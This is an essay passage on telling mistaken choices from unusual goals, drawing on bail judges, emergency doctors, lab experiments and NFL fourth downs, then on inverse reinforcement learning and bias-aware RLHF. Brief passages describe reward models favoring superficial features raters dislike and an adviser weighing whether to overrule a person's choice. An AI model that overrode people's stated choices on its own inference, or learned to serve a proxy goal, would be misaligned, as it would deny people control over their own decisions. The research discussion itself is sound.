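In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024), Rambachan asks what we would have to assume to call such a judge mistaken. Rambachan points out that comparing an algorithm with all the judges together works only if they share the same preferences and private information, and if those preferences don't vary with the defendant's characteristics. Rambachan instead tests each judge separately and lets preferences and private information differ between judges.

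The test assumes that a judge dislikes two kinds of error. Releasing someone who fails to appear has a cost $a$, and jailing someone who would have appeared has a cost $b$. A judge who puts the risk of failing to appear at $q$ should release the defendant when

$$q \le t, \qquad \text{where } t = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The cutoff $t$ expresses the judge's values, and a judge may set it anywhere. The important assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that only some of the recorded facts about defendants can affect the cutoff. The researcher decides which facts may affect the judge's preferences (perhaps race and age) and which may affect only the judge's beliefs about risk (perhaps past failures to appear). Under this assumption, a judge may be harsher on young defendants out of dislike alone, but if the judge treats two defendants of the same race and age differently, it must be because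 one seems riskier.

Among defendants of the same race and age, everyone the judge released should therefore have seemed to be below the cutoff, and everyone the judge jailed should have seemed to be above it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, this must also be true of the average results. For any two groups $g$ and $h$ within that set,

$$\text{failure rate of those released from } g \;\le\; t \;\le\; \text{failure rate of those jailed from } h.$$

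If the people a judge releases from one group miss court more often than the people jailed from another would have, the judge has ranked them wrongly. The judge may have seen something in the courtroom that justified an individual decision, but such private information can't excuse the overall pattern. If the judge had read it correctly, the released defendants would still have been less likely to miss court, on average, than the jailed ones.

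We can't observe how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released, but random assignment of cases to judges lets us calculate an upper limit. Suppose lenient judges release 90% of a low-risk group and 10% of those released miss court, which is 9% of the whole group. Even if all the jailed defendants would also have missed court, the total would be at most 19%. Suppose a stricter judge releases 70% of the same kind of defendants and 10% of those miss court, which is 7% of the group. The 30% this judge jailed can then add at most 12 percentage points, so their failure rate is at most 12/30, or 40%. If this judge also releases high-risk defendants of the same race and age who miss court 45% of the time, no single risk cutoff can justify both jailing the first group and releasing the second.

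### Which judges failed the test

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases. That was still too few to compare defendants fact by fact, because even reducing each recorded fact to a yes or no gave 134,062 kinds of defendant, with about four cases of each. Rambachan therefore used other judges' cases to build a model of risk, sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, and looked for wrong rankings between the levels.

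The table shows how many of the 25 judges failed under different assumptions about what may affect their preferences. The last column allows for a few judges failing by chance because so many were tested.

| What may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed | After correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
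| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The study's main finding, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, therefore means at least five of these 25. This is a lower bound because the test can miss some judges' mistakes. The last row has the most failures, even though its assumptions allow judges the most freedom, which might be expected to reduce failures. This is probably because Rambachan re-estimated and regrouped the risks within each set of defendants, which changes what the test can detect.

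The clearest errors all involved defendants whose predicted risk was very high or very low, and most involved Black defendants. The judges who failed seemed to react too little to the difference between safe and risky defendants. Rambachan illustrates this with two defendants whose true risks are 80% and 20%. A judge who estimates them at 67% and 33% ranks them correctly but sees a fourfold difference in the odds when the true difference is sixteenfold.

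These results also bear on when to override a person's choice. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. Replacing them only for very high-risk and very low-risk defendants never did worse than the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%, depending on how one weighs unnecessary jailing against missed court dates. Replacing them for every defendant worsened the worst-case result by up to 25% under some weightings, perhaps because these judges knew useful things about the medium-risk defendants.

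### If the exclusion restriction is wrong

A judge who fails the test has either made a mistake or cares about something the researcher assumed did not matter. Suppose a judge jails a man accused of a minor assault to protect the victim, even though the man would almost certainly come to court. The same judge releases a habitual shoplifter of the same race and age who often misses court. Both charges are misdemeanors, so none of the four versions of the test allows for the difference between them. The judge would count as mistaken despite having pursued a sensible aim without error.

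Rambachan partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with a broader outcome, whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and found similar results. But we could always suggest that the judges had some other aim. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact may affect the judges' preferences, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs, as long as the judges could have had some useful private information. The same is true if the researcher places no limit on what jailed defendants might have done if released, since the judge might have known exactly who would miss court. A study therefore needs both an exclusion restriction and a way to limit the missing outcomes.

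Rambachan says a researcher can justify an exclusion restriction by following earlier studies, by relying on a law or moral rule about what should influence the decision, or by checking whether the result holds under a range of restrictions. The legal justification is the least useful for finding hidden objectives, because judges may consider something the law forbids them to consider. A researcher using the test would then wrongly conclude that they predict poorly.

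Researchers are still working on the problem of missing outcomes. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for judging a proposed AI system when the only data come from the human decisions it is meant to improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated the methods on a criminal justice case. Better estimates of the missing outcomes would make tests like Rambachan's more powerful, but we could not infer from them what judges want.

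### Doctors who test too much and too little

Emergency room doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. The tests are expensive and carry some risk, and hospitals earn money from them, so economists have usually blamed unnecessary testing on financial incentives. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked at which patients doctors tested.

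Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test. They also failed to test many whose risk was predictably high, some of whom soon had serious heart trouble or died. An early version of the study, from 2019, estimated that about 53% of the expensive tests were wasted. It also found that about 43% of the possible gains from better testing would come from testing patients doctors had missed.

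A simple financial motive would lead doctors to test patients at lower levels of risk, which would explain the wasted tests. But it can't explain why doctors also fail to test some high-risk patients, since those tests are both profitable and medically justified. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

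Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than with bail, because later records show whether an untested patient had a heart attack after going home. Doctors might still have had good reasons not to test some of these patients, such as frailty. To check this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived when staffing made tests more likely with those who arrived when it made tests less likely, a difference unrelated to the patients themselves. The comparison supported both findings.

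A more complicated motive could still produce both errors. Missing a heart attack looks careless if the patient had chest pain, but is easier to forgive if the symptoms were unusual. A doctor who mainly wanted to avoid blame might therefore test too many patients with chest pain and too few of those with unusual symptoms. The study is strong evidence against greed as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against fear of blame, the motive most often suggested for coaches.

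### People who reconsider

Researchers can also let people judge their own choices. Economists normally assume that people choose what they prefer. Kirby Nielsen, an economist who studies mistaken choices, told Caltech that if people's choices don't reliably show what they prefer, researchers need to consider "the principles they like and the mistakes that they make".

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

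1. Participants saw six general principles for choosing between gambles. One said that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each principle, they could let it make a choice for them or keep the choice for themselves, and the result could affect what they were paid.
2. They chose between gambles in 33 questions, many of which were known to lead people to violate the principles.
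3. Whenever their choices conflicted with a principle they had accepted, they saw the two side by side. They could change the choices, drop the principle, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

About 85% of participants accepted each principle. Those who had accepted a principle violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, so accepting a principle did not make participants more likely to follow it. When shown that their choices conflicted with a principle they had accepted, participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases and dropped the principle in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices that participants changed as mistakes, since participants understood more when they revised them than when they first made them.

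Participants might have revised their choices just to please the experimenters. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reverse of each principle, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of participants accepted these absurd rules. But those who did changed their choices to fit one in 20% of conflicts, so some of the 47% may also reflect a willingness to follow any rule they were shown.

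A follow-up with 500 people online had weaker results. It tested only independence, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same way with a third.

| Rule that the choices violated | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their reverses, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
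| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The online participants were as willing to change their choices for the absurd rule as for the sensible one, so their revisions are poor evidence that the original choices were mistakes. Those who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to adopt what independence recommended than to drop it. They may have had more mistakes to correct, or they may have deferred to the rule.

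Conflicts that people leave unresolved are hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that participants got tired. In a version where rejecting a principle cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. But some participants may have liked a principle in general and still thought a particular gamble deserved an exception.

### Applying the tests to coaches

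Rambachan's test would miss the mistake people most often attribute to coaches. It detects a judge who ranks cases wrongly, but not one who overestimates every defendant's risk to the same degree, because that judge makes the same decisions as an accurate one with a stricter cutoff. Similarly, a coach who is equally pessimistic about every attempt will still go for it on the plays most likely to work, so he will pass the test however many good chances he gives up.

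The test could catch a coach who fails to notice what makes one attempt better than another. Brill and colleagues found that coaches hardly respond to the bookmakers' forecast, which seems similar to the judges' weak reaction to risk. A researcher using the test would need a fact that changes the chance of success but not the blame for failing. An injury to an important defender might change both, because failing against a weakened defense could look worse. The researcher would also have to account for coaches' private information without random assignment, since a bold coach may have chosen his job or built his team with fourth downs in mind. Third downs would help with the missing outcomes, because teams nearly always try for the yards.

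Football also mostly lacks the pattern that revealed the doctors' mistakes, which was errors in both directions. The coaches in Romer's study nearly always erred toward kicking, and a single motive, such as avoiding blame, can easily explain errors in one direction.

Researchers could learn more by asking coaches, before many third-and-1 and fourth-and-1 plays, how likely an attempt is to succeed. Pessimism alone explains a kick on fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40 only if the coach underestimates his chances by 25 percentage points. With 100 third-down plays, the margin of error on the actual success rate would be about 10 points, so an average underestimate of 25 points would be obvious. If coaches' estimates were accurate for both downs, pessimism about the play could not explain why they kick.

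A coach who gives an accurate estimate could still misjudge the break-even probability, so the researcher would also have to ask about the chances of winning used to calculate it. Coaches might also shade their answers to justify what they had already decided. Laboratory researchers usually address this by paying for accuracy, but the payment would mean little to someone who earns millions of dollars a year. Answers would be more believable if they were confidential and collected before the coach knew which decisions he would face.

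A version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could then show coaches their own decisions. A coach could say in advance whether he always wants the option with the higher overall chance of winning, and see where his kicks conflict with that rule. If he changed his mind in private but kept kicking in games, fear of blame would be a likely reason. If he understood the numbers and still preferred the punt when nobody else would know, that would point to a dislike of the gamble itself.

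The laboratory results suggest that many coaches might not give a clear answer. Of the six principles, the closest to this rule says that people should choose a gamble that gives them a better chance of winning more money. More participants accepted it than any other principle (90%), but they were also least likely to correct their choices when these conflicted with it. They did so in 29% of conflicts and left 49% unresolved. The football rule is harder because a coach also has to combine the chance that the play succeeds with the chances of winning afterwards. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest this step for future research but did not test it. The researcher would also need to show coaches some recommendations from a deliberately bad chart. If coaches accepted those as readily as the good ones, their revisions would show only that they defer to charts.

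## How an AI system can learn goals from people who make mistakes

An AI system that learns from people usually has only a record of their choices and an assumption about how those choices relate to their goals, because it can rarely interview them.

### The noisy-choice model

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes optimal behavior plus "decision-noise", as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) puts it. The most common formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially likelier:

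$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a')}}.$$

Here $V(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves the person's goals, including its likely consequences, and the sum runs over all available actions. $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one.

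With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the difference in value. Suppose a coach cares only about winning, we measure value in percentage points of win probability, and $\beta$ is 1. He will go for it 92% of the time when doing so adds 2.5 points, but only 52% of the time when it adds 0.1. The formula therefore makes serious errors rarer than minor ones, which is much of its appeal.

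Economists have used this formula since the 1970s, and AI developers use a version of it to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that people's choices are likely under the formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give $\beta$ one fixed value for every person and comparison.

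### How caution comes to look like a goal

A coach who follows the formula and wants only to win may make many errors, but on any given play he is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. In the first quarters Romer studied, coaches kicked on 90% of the fourth downs where going for it was better on average, which random error can't explain. A system that allows only for random error must therefore infer that coaches want something that kicking gives them.

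We can calculate how much coaches would have to value kicking for its own sake to explain their choices. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35 and 40, teams kicked about half the time, although going for it added about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of winning. Under the formula, an even split means the coach valued the two options equally. A system that already accounts for the value he places on winning will therefore infer that kicking itself is worth about 2.5 percentage points of win probability to him. The same reasoning gives about 5 percentage points on fourth and goal from the 1.

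A system that treated all the fourth downs where Romer found an attempt worthwhile as one kind of situation would be more cautious than the coaches. It would interpret their 959 kicks as intended and their 109 attempts as mistakes, so it would kick every time.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that a system using the noisy-choice model is guaranteed to find a goal with the right best actions if and only if the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. When this condition holds, the model can be quite wrong about how people err and still lead to the right advice. The condition fails on fourth downs, where the most common choice was often the worse one.

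The noisy-choice formula can describe how a language model chooses exactly and still mislead. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), it picks the token by a rule mathematically identical to the formula. The study used this to estimate several models' attitudes to risk from their choices between investment portfolios. The models were coherent about the economic content, but they often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the label or position changed. An AI system that took those choices at face value would infer that the models prefer certain labels, much as it would infer from punts that coaches like kicking.

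The learning system can add its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models trained to predict which answers people prefer. Superficial features such as wordiness had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so the models had learned to favor features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

### Inferring goals and errors together

The obvious remedy is to let the system consider systematic errors as well as random ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gave an early demonstration with a program that inferred people's preferences, false beliefs and weaknesses from the routes they took to lunch on a small map.

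In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. Another branch of the donut store was closer to where she started, so her behavior makes little sense if she simply preferred either the cafe or the donuts. It makes sense if she meant to reach the cafe but gave in to temptation when she got near the donuts.

The program represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k$ at 1 and time in days, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The program considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise, and weighed them by Bayes' rule:

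$$P(\text{goals, beliefs, biases} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid \text{goals, beliefs, biases}) \times P(\text{goals, beliefs, biases}).$$

In one test, the person ate at the donut store on two trips out of three. The program still gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the cafe, whereas a version that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues then showed 120 volunteers evidence that Alice liked the cafe and asked them to explain routes like hers. The volunteers also rated temptation as the best explanation.

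This inference works for Alice because the competing explanations don't all predict her odd route. But the three coaches described earlier, one pessimistic, one averse to losses and one afraid of blame, make the same call on every fourth down, so the first term on the right is the same for all three. A system that starts by giving these explanations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% will still give them those probabilities after seeing a thousand punts.

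*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied joint inference to language models, which are useful test subjects because an experimenter can tell them what to value. The researchers gave models 24 profiles of priorities and had them play three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. They then fitted each model's preferences together with several flaws in its decision-making, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional lapses.

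A model that allowed for these flaws predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and fitting it to one game helped predict choices in the others. Better prediction doesn't prove that the inferred goals are right, since Shah and colleagues' network predicted behavior well but got the goals almost entirely wrong. The broad match between the inferred and assigned priorities is more reassuring. Where they differed, either the inference was wrong or the language model hadn't adopted its assigned priorities, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

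### When errors reveal more than perfect choices

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an AI system can often learn more about a person's goals from biased decisions than from flawless ones, provided it knows the bias. They simulated people with various biases, because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true goals, and measured how much the system could learn about the simulated people's goals.

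In one simulation, a driver faced traffic ahead and had one of four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned well ahead merged between two other cars under every goal, so watching this driver revealed almost nothing about the goal. A short-sighted driver tried to pass by going off the road if it cared a lot about speed, and merged if it cared less. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave about as much information as narrowing the four goals to two.

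A coach's mistakes can likewise reveal how much he thinks is at stake, if he errs more often on close calls. A perfect coach goes for it whether that gains 0.1 points or 5, so his choices show only which option he ranks higher.

In small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that all but one of the biases they tried were, at some strength, more informative than perfect choice. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses, including loss aversion, one of the main explanations for coaches' caution.

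These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When the system wrongly treated systematic errors as noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its original guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noise, and confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did little harm. But both kinds of short-sightedness are errors, whereas confusing a pessimistic coach with one who fears blame means mistaking an error for a goal. The simulations don't show that this would be harmless.

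### How accurate the assumptions have to be

A later mathematical result is much less encouraging about approximate models. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in an inferred goal on a scale from 0, where it ranks all possible ways of behaving exactly as the true goal does, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. They proved that no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the system is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what the person's actions lead to.

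A loan illustrates the result about discounting. A loan at exactly the interest rate someone uses to value the future makes that person neither better nor worse off, so it doesn't affect their choices. A system that assumes a certain rate therefore can't infer from those choices whether the person's goals include a huge loan at that rate. If the true rate is slightly different, the loan does matter, and a big enough loan outweighs everything else.

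For coaches, the more important assumption is about what actions lead to, including the chance that an attempt succeeds, which a pessimistic coach greatly underestimates. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that most methods also assume people are neutral about risk, although people often aren't.

Skalse and Abate's result seems to contradict Chan and colleagues, who found that an approximate model of bias was often good enough. The findings differ mostly because the researchers set different standards. Skalse and Abate wanted a guarantee that holds for every conceivable goal, including absurd ones with enormous hidden loans. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues allowed only 64 possible goals and measured average performance. Ruling out strange goals in advance can avoid some of the worst cases, as long as it doesn't also rule out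 the true one. A short list of a coach's possible goals might exclude the true one if it left out job security.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues tried a practical remedy on language models. They kept the noisy-choice formula but gave each human judgment its own $\beta$. A separate language model estimated the probability $D$ that a judgment reflected a known bias, and the system then set

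$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which a judgment starts to lose much of its weight and $k$ is how sharply it does so. A judgment that looks sound gets a $\beta$ near 1, and one that looks biased gets a $\beta$ near 0.

They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases. In one well-known example, about a woman who cares about social justice, most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated human feedback that favored the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on this feedback, the language model correctly answered 42.4% of the larger set of questions. Training with a fixed $\beta$ reduced that to under 2%, while the adjusted version raised it to 67.6%.

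Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorem would lead us to expect the collapse, because the biased answer was the most common one. Changing $\beta$ for all the judgments together can't help, since the biased answer would still outweigh the sound one. When biased judgments outnumber sound ones by three to one, each biased judgment has to count for less than a third as much as a sound one for the sound ones to prevail. On the fourth downs where Romer's coaches should have gone for it, a kick would have to count for less than about a ninth as much as an attempt. Coaches kicked all nine times on fourth and goal from the 2, so discounting the kicks there would leave nothing to learn from.

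The method also depends on a judge that can recognize the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the rate of right answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed $\beta$. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the rate barely changed. The test questions had agreed right answers, and experiments had documented the biases for decades. But whether a punt is an error is still in dispute, so the judge's verdict on a punt would be an opinion that the system then treats as evidence.

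Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it overrules people's explicit preferences. They defend their method by limiting it to well-established biases, a limit that would exclude most fourth-down decisions.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

All these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but people often get better at pursuing their goals while a system is watching. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone who starts out making poor choices and improves. The learner acts repeatedly and sees the reward of each action, while the observer sees only the actions.

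They considered two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may improve in any way at all, as long as the average loss from not having chosen the best action shrinks toward zero. If $R^*(a)$ is the true reward of action $a$, $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is the action taken at time $t$, the total regret after $T$ decisions is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\right],$$

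and it must grow more slowly than $T$. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, the average loss is 10% of the maximum after 100 decisions and 1% after 10,000.

A Boltzmann learner follows the noisy-choice formula but uses its current estimates of the rewards instead of the true rewards. Those estimates get closer to the truth over time, but its choices always remain noisy.

The table shows what the observer can recover from each. "Guaranteed" means that some method makes the observer's average error shrink toward zero. "Impossible" means that every method fails for at least one learner. The results are the same whether the learner faces one repeated decision or moves between different situations.

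| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How likely a noisy chooser with the true rewards would be to take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

In the simple method behind the first guarantee, the observer assumes that the learner's last action is the best one. The observer's guesses are then the learner's choices, one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most one more than the learner's. When there are several situations, the observer remembers the learner's last action in each, and its extra loss is at most the number of situations.

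To prove impossibility, suppose the learner always takes the same action. This is perfect behavior if only that action is worth anything, but also if all actions are worth the same. The observer sees identical records in the two cases, so any guess it makes will be far off in at least one of them, however long it watches.

If a coach always punts on fourth and 15, an observer can't tell whether going for it would be slightly worse than punting or disastrous. The size of the difference doesn't matter while conditions stay the same, but a system needs an estimate of it to advise him after a rule change.

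The Boltzmann learner gives more away, because its occasional poor choices show how it ranks the alternatives. The observer counts how often it has taken each action and runs the noisy-choice formula backwards. If $N(a)$ is the number of times the learner has taken action $a$, the estimated difference between two rewards is

$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N(a)}{N(b)}.$$

The observer can infer only differences between rewards from the counts, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards in advance. The observer must also know $\beta$. Early choices based on poor estimates distort the counts, but later choices gradually outweigh them. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster.

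This guarantee becomes weak when the learner rarely takes some action, because the error bound is divided by the frequency of the rarest action. In their own half, the coaches in Romer's study went for it on 7 of the 512 first-quarter fourth downs where that was the better choice. At that frequency, the bound is about 73 times as large as it would be from counting error alone.

For a single repeated decision, the guarantee about rewards also limits the loss from choosing the action with the highest estimated reward. If every estimate is within some small amount of the true reward, that action's true reward is at most twice that amount below the best action's. The conjectures, if true, would add a bound that doesn't get worse when some actions are rare.

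Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their learners differ from real people. A perfect Boltzmann learner would need to calculate the value of every action exactly, which people can't do. The researchers also don't have results yet for rewards that vary by chance.

### Watching coaches for twenty years

This approach seems at first to suit NFL coaches. On fourth and 1, they went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024. A system that used the formula to infer preferences from each season separately would find that coaches preferred kicking by $0.3/\beta$ in 2014 and going for it by $0.9/\beta$ in 2024. If the system assumed that coaches were learning, it could reconcile these results by treating the later choices as better evidence of their goals, and would conclude that going for it had served those goals all along.

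But coaches fit the learner models poorly. In the models, a learner sees the true reward of each action, while a coach sees a win or a loss that depends mostly on other things. A no-regret learner also improves eventually, but the theory doesn't specify how soon, and coaches attempted as many fourth-down conversions per game in 2014 as in 2004. An observer who applied the theory in 2014 and trusted the latest choices would have advised kicking on the average fourth and 1.

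A more serious problem is that the theory assumes a fixed goal. If coaches went for it more often because they were now blamed less for failing, their earlier punts were sound choices under a different reward. A system that treated those punts as beginners' errors would wrongly assume that the coaches had the same goals then as they did later. Many of the coaches in the later seasons were also different people from those in the earlier ones.

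### When to correct and when to ask

A system that has to act can't wait for certainty about whether a choice was a mistake. Imagine an adviser who sees a coach about to punt and thinks there is a 60% chance that he is making a mistake by his own standards. Correcting a mistake would be worth 2.5 to him. If he isn't mistaken, overruling him would cost him 2. The units could be percentage points of win probability, or whatever else the coach values by the same amount. On average, correcting him yields

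$$0.6 \times 2.5 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.7.$$

Leaving him alone yields zero, so if those are the adviser's only two options, it should correct him. If it could ask him and get a perfectly reliable answer, it would correct only the real mistakes, which yields $0.6 \times 2.5 = 1.5$. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.8, and the adviser should ask if the interruption does less harm than that.

The value of asking depends on how unsure the adviser is about what to *do*. With these stakes, correcting the coach's choice and leaving it alone are equally good when the chance of a mistake is 44%. A perfect answer is worth the most at that point, about 1.1, but only 0.1 when the chance is 95%. With the clock running, even a useful question may take too long, but a question asked between games could settle how to treat every similar play for the rest of the season.

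Real answers are less reliable. If the coach's answer is right with probability $r$, whichever way the truth lies, following it yields

$$0.6r \times 2.5 - 0.4(1-r) \times 2 = 2.3r - 0.8.$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Yield from following it | Gain over correcting without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 65% | 0.70 | about zero |

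Below about 65%, the answer shouldn't change what the adviser does, so there is no point in asking.

Someone who misunderstands a decision will usually defend it, so coaches are more likely to call a mistake deliberate than to call a deliberate choice a mistake. If coaches who meant to punt always say so, asking helps only if mistaken coaches admit the mistake more than 47% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants changed their choices in 47% of conflicts with a principle they had accepted, which would be right at the threshold if every conflict were a mistake.

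People's stated preferences may also fail to predict what they do when their goals conflict. Abels and colleagues found that language models' answers on 15 standard tests of preferences did not consistently predict their choices in the games. How a system asks about preferences could matter too. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to translate a system's inferences about someone's preferences into plain language and back, so the person can read and edit them. A coach might not understand a number in a reward function, but he could respond to a sentence such as "You would give up two percentage points of win probability to avoid a failed attempt."

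The system could also get a second opinion from a judge. Horter and colleagues added random errors to their judge's ratings until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. By their measure, the judge still did more good than harm, although the ratio of good to harm fell from 1.84 to 1.12. Random errors are easier to tolerate than consistent ones, though, and a judge trained on decades of football commentary might share the coaches' bias and consistently err toward kicking.

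### Whose goal the system should serve

Even a perfect answer from the coach would reveal only the coach's goals. In the earlier example of fourth and 1 at the opponent's 35 to 40, going for it raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points and fails 36% of the time. If the coach expects the blame for a failure to hurt him as much as a 10-point drop in the chance of winning, the risk of blame is equivalent to losing 3.6 points on average. Going for it then leaves him 1.1 points worse off by his own standards, while the owner, who wants to win, is 2.5 points better off. An adviser should therefore recommend the kick if it works for the coach and the attempt if it works for the owner.

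Better inference makes this conflict between coach and owner worse. A crude system might dismiss a coach's caution as error and, by luck, do what the owner wants. A system that correctly identifies the fear of blame will treat avoiding blame as one of the coach's goals and protect it. If a team trained a play-calling system on its coaches' decisions, the system could learn to call plays that protect a coach's job, even though the system has no job to lose.

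Something similar can happen with language models when the people who rate the answers are not the people who use them. A rater working quickly may reward an answer that is easy to approve, and the model then applies that preference in conversations with everyone else. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that anyone who delegates a financial decision to a model also gives authority to the model's preferences.

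Developers have to decide whose wishes count, because no inference method can settle that question. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Under the revised Spec, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want.

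Giving priority to instructions avoids much of the guesswork about punts, since a coach who says "kick" has at least said what he wants done. But an instruction is also a choice, and a pessimistic coach would give the same one as a coach who fears blame. The word "ordinarily" allows for cases where following an instruction would not serve its purpose, and a model would still have to recognize them.

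The Spec deals with conflicts between people by ranking their authority. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what developers allow. If a team owner had a developer build a fourth-down adviser to maximize wins, a coach using it could not redirect it to protect his job. If the coach commissioned it himself, the adviser could reasonably take his job into account. In either case, the coach could ignore its advice and punt.
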